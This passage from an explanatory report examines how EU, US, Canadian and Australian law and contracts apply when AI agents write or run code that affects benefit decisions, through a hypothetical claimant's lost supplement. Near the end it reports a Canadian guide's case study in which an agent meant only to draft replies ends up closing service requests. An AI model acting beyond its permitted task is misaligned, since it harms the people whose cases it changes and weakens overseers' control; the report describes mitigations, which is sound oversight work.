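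Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

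The decision supports the view that an agency cannot blame its AI agent as if the agent were an independent person, but its reach is limited. It came from a small-claims tribunal, which Business Law Today points out is not a court. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means that a business carelessly made an untrue statement and a customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Anna did not rely on a statement; the program stopped paying her. Rivers also based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, and a benefits agency's relationship with a claimant is different.

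Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the ruling leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. Rivers did not have to consider whether the airline could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

### When integration code counts as plumbing

Rules on automated decisions apply to decisions about people, and it is not obvious that the link made one. The agency can say that the old benefits program stopped the supplement, as it always has when it finds two adults, and that the link only passed it a number. But the clerks who used to type "1" for households with a carer were exercising judgement, and the link replaced that judgement. If someone reruns Anna's case with the clerk's entry and changes nothing else, the payment continues. The link therefore determined the outcome, even though it contains no instruction to stop a payment.

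Rules that apply only to AI leave another gap, because the finished link contains no AI even though an agent wrote it. The agency may also have stopped using the agent months before the mistake. The table shows how five sets of rules probably apply in December 2026.

| Rules | Fixed link that an agent wrote | Agent that updates the household record itself |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside | Probably high-risk if the update feeds a benefit decision, but the duties start later |
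| GDPR, Article 22 | Inside if the link determines the outcome and nobody really reviews it | Same test |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably outside | Inside if its output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Canada's directive | Inside if it replaces or assists judgement | Same test |
| Australian law | No general statute, but a program that makes a decision under legislation needs legal authority | Same |

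Schmitz and colleagues found that well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. An agency that classifies the link as technical infrastructure may therefore never assess its effect on claimants.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission points out that much automated decision-making software does not meet this definition. The finished integration code follows a fixed rule, so it is probably outside the Act. This is not certain, because the Act's preamble excludes systems whose rules come solely from people, and here an agent wrote the rule. But a court could reasonably find that the agent took the rule from a manual written by people,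 and that the code infers nothing when it runs.

The legal position changes if an agent updates the number of adults at run time. The Act classifies AI for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk. Where several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would treat them as one system, so that a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. This explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. A procedural component can avoid the high-risk classification only if it is genuinely separable and its results do not materially influence the case. Anna's household count does not meet these conditions. It is uncertain whether the combination rule applies here, because the Commission's draft refers to combinations of AI systems and the old benefits program is not AI.

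The Commission's examples in *Essential Services* show that a system's classification depends heavily on where its information goes. A system that compares an application with external databases and then decides on eligibility is high-risk. A chatbot that tells a caseworker a fact, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the caseworker has to review the information and the chatbot doesn't evaluate it. An agent that shows a clerk the number of adults might therefore be exempt, while one that sends the same number straight to the payment program would not be. Having a person approve the result does not by itself change the classification. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not bind the courts.

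For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logging and a design that lets people oversee and stop the system. An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The agency must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for benefits, because if Anna noticed the missing supplement after a year, the agency could already have lawfully deleted the relevant log. The Horizon cases show that people may need such records decades later.

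These duties don't yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for uses such as benefit decisions from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that starts updating household records now could therefore run until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, if nobody substantially modifies it.

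The EU AI Act also limits a model supplier's defence that it sold only a general tool. The European Commission would not accept an exclusion of high-risk uses in the terms of service if the supplier's marketing promotes those uses. But an agency or contractor that adapts a general-purpose model to assess benefit claims can itself become the "provider", the party with most of the duties for the system. An agency could become the provider without realising it, by giving a general office agent a new task.

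### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies whether or not the software contains AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. A decision still counts as solely automated if a clerk approves every result without looking at it.

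The argument that integration code only passes data between systems is weaker under the GDPR than under the AI Act. In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, a company that calculated credit scores for banks told the EU's Court of Justice that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A household count that automatically ends a supplement has at least as much influence, but a court could still distinguish the two because a count is a simple fact and a score is an evaluation.

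Anna could also ask the agency to correct inaccurate data, a right that applies to any use of personal data, including by integration code. That would not help much, because the register correctly shows two adults living at her address, and the mistake is in how the benefits agency uses that fact.

### The United States

In April 2025, the US budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. Its main requirements include risk management for high-impact AI and a chief AI officer at each agency, according to *Memo 25-21* in AGORA's database of AI policies. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an article by the law firm Wiley, defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025)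 kept this definition and required agencies to report each high-impact use individually, even when it relied on ordinary commercial software.

An agent that updates Anna's household record could meet the definition of high-impact, because the number of adults in the household decides the claim. The fixed link probably would not, because the memorandum covers only software that operates at least partly using AI. An agency could therefore use an agent to write many such programs without having to report any of them as high-impact.

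The memorandum is also addressed to federal agencies, so it wouldn't directly govern a state system such as Michigan's. A claimant would normally have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional right to fair procedure.

### Canada

Canada's directive comes closest to closing the gap because it applies to any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists fixed rules and robotic process automation alongside AI. The directive covers systems that perform only an intermediate step, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes matching data from several sources and presenting the result to an officer, which is a common task for integration code.

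But the Government of Canada does not apply the directive to calculations, simple clerical checks or "straightforward criteria" from laws or regulations. In Anna's case, the age limit of 67 is such a criterion, but "living alone" is not, because officials had to decide what it means and clerks then had to decide how to treat carers. The link should therefore fall under the directive, but a team that had read only the manual could honestly believe that the link just counted adults and involved no judgement. Missing the clerks' unwritten exception would then lead to both the wrong payment and the wrong legal classification.

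The directive covers systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones only after a significant modification. Routine maintenance and moving a system unchanged to another host don't count as significant. A new link that changes how an old program treats some claimants should count, since the test is whether the change could affect the decision. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and excludes some important ones, such as the tax agency.

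Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department with a system in scope must publish an impact assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. In the 2023 version, a person must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the latest amendment in June 2025, proposes that departments also record complaints and staff overrides of the system. For integration code, such records could show, for example, that staff override the system only for households with a carer.

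### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that even simple code can produce unlawful results, since it needed only division to raise unlawful debts. The Parliament of Australia's committee chapter *Automated decision-making* accordingly includes traditional rules-based systems in its definition of automated decision-making. Yet Australia has no general statute on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise them, some with detailed safeguards and others with none.

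Legislation must expressly allow a system itself to make an administrative decision under it, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). This requirement would apply to a program that cancels the supplement. It is less clear whether it would apply to a link that supplies the number of adults to another program, and the agency might say that the second program has the power to decide.

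In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Independent MP Kate Chaney has introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. It would carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). In September the government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own plan, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website. Both the bill and the government's plan would need to define a decision broadly enough to include the data that determine it, or the next faulty link between systems could fall outside the reform.

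### What the contract should settle

Where the law leaves a gap, the agency can fill part of it by contract, starting with a right to the code. Under the 2023 version of Canada's directive, a department that uses proprietary software for automated decisions must receive and keep every released version of the software. The government must also retain the right to test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts examine it. Without such rights, an agency that disputes the cause of an error has to rely on the contractor's account.

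For agent-written code, the contract should also cover the audit trail of how the agent wrote it, including all test results. These records may be stored in the contractor's account with the model supplier and could be lost when the account closes. The contractor should have to disclose its use of agents, since it may not be evident from the finished code.

US procurement rules deal with some of this. Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance* describes memorandum M-25-22 as covering performance monitoring, intellectual property and protection against dependence on one supplier. But the memorandum itself, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text. By the same logic, the exemption might cover a widely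 used programming editor with some AI suggestions, but it would not cover a dedicated coding agent.

Correction costs are easy to overlook. Suppose the link wrongly stops the supplement for 750 households with a carer, and the agency notices after ten months. It owes them

750 × €40 × 10 = €300,000

but it would have owed this money anyway, so it can't normally claim it from the contractor. Its real loss is the cost of putting things right. If each case takes two hours of staff time at €50 an hour, that is €75,000. A contract that limits the contractor's liability to the €30,000 price of the link would leave the agency with at least €45,000 of this, even if it proved that the contractor was at fault. If the link had overpaid people instead, any money the agency couldn't recover would be a further loss.

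The contract can divide the costs of an agent's errors by cause. The agency might pay if its documents were incomplete, and the contractor if the AI agent skipped a document or wrote code that departs from one. The contract could also require the contractor to report any similar error it finds in another customer's code, because an agent that misread a rule for one agency may have misread it for others.

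### Official guidance on agents

Canada has also published a *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, under which every agent has a named human owner. The owner remains accountable even when the agent acts within its permissions. Departments should keep logs that the agent can't alter and have a way to stop the agent from outside. A person should approve any action that changes a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. An update to Anna's household record might appear to meet both conditions, even though it stops a payment.

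In one of the guide's case studies, a similar side effect occurs when an agent meant only to draft replies starts closing service requests, because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved. The Government of Canada recommends removing the agent's ability to send replies or change a request's status, pausing the agent automatically if it tries, and preparing a simple way to reopen the affected cases.

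This guidance gives claimants no new right to compensation, but it makes it harder for an official to say that nobody was in charge. It is mainly about agents that act at run time. An agency could also name an owner for each program an agent has written, but it would need to adapt one part of the advice. Under the guidance, a department should pause, reassign or deactivate an agent when its owner leaves. Pausing the nightly link would leave the benefits system with outdated records and itself cause wrong payments, so the agency has to appoint a new owner before the old one leaves.
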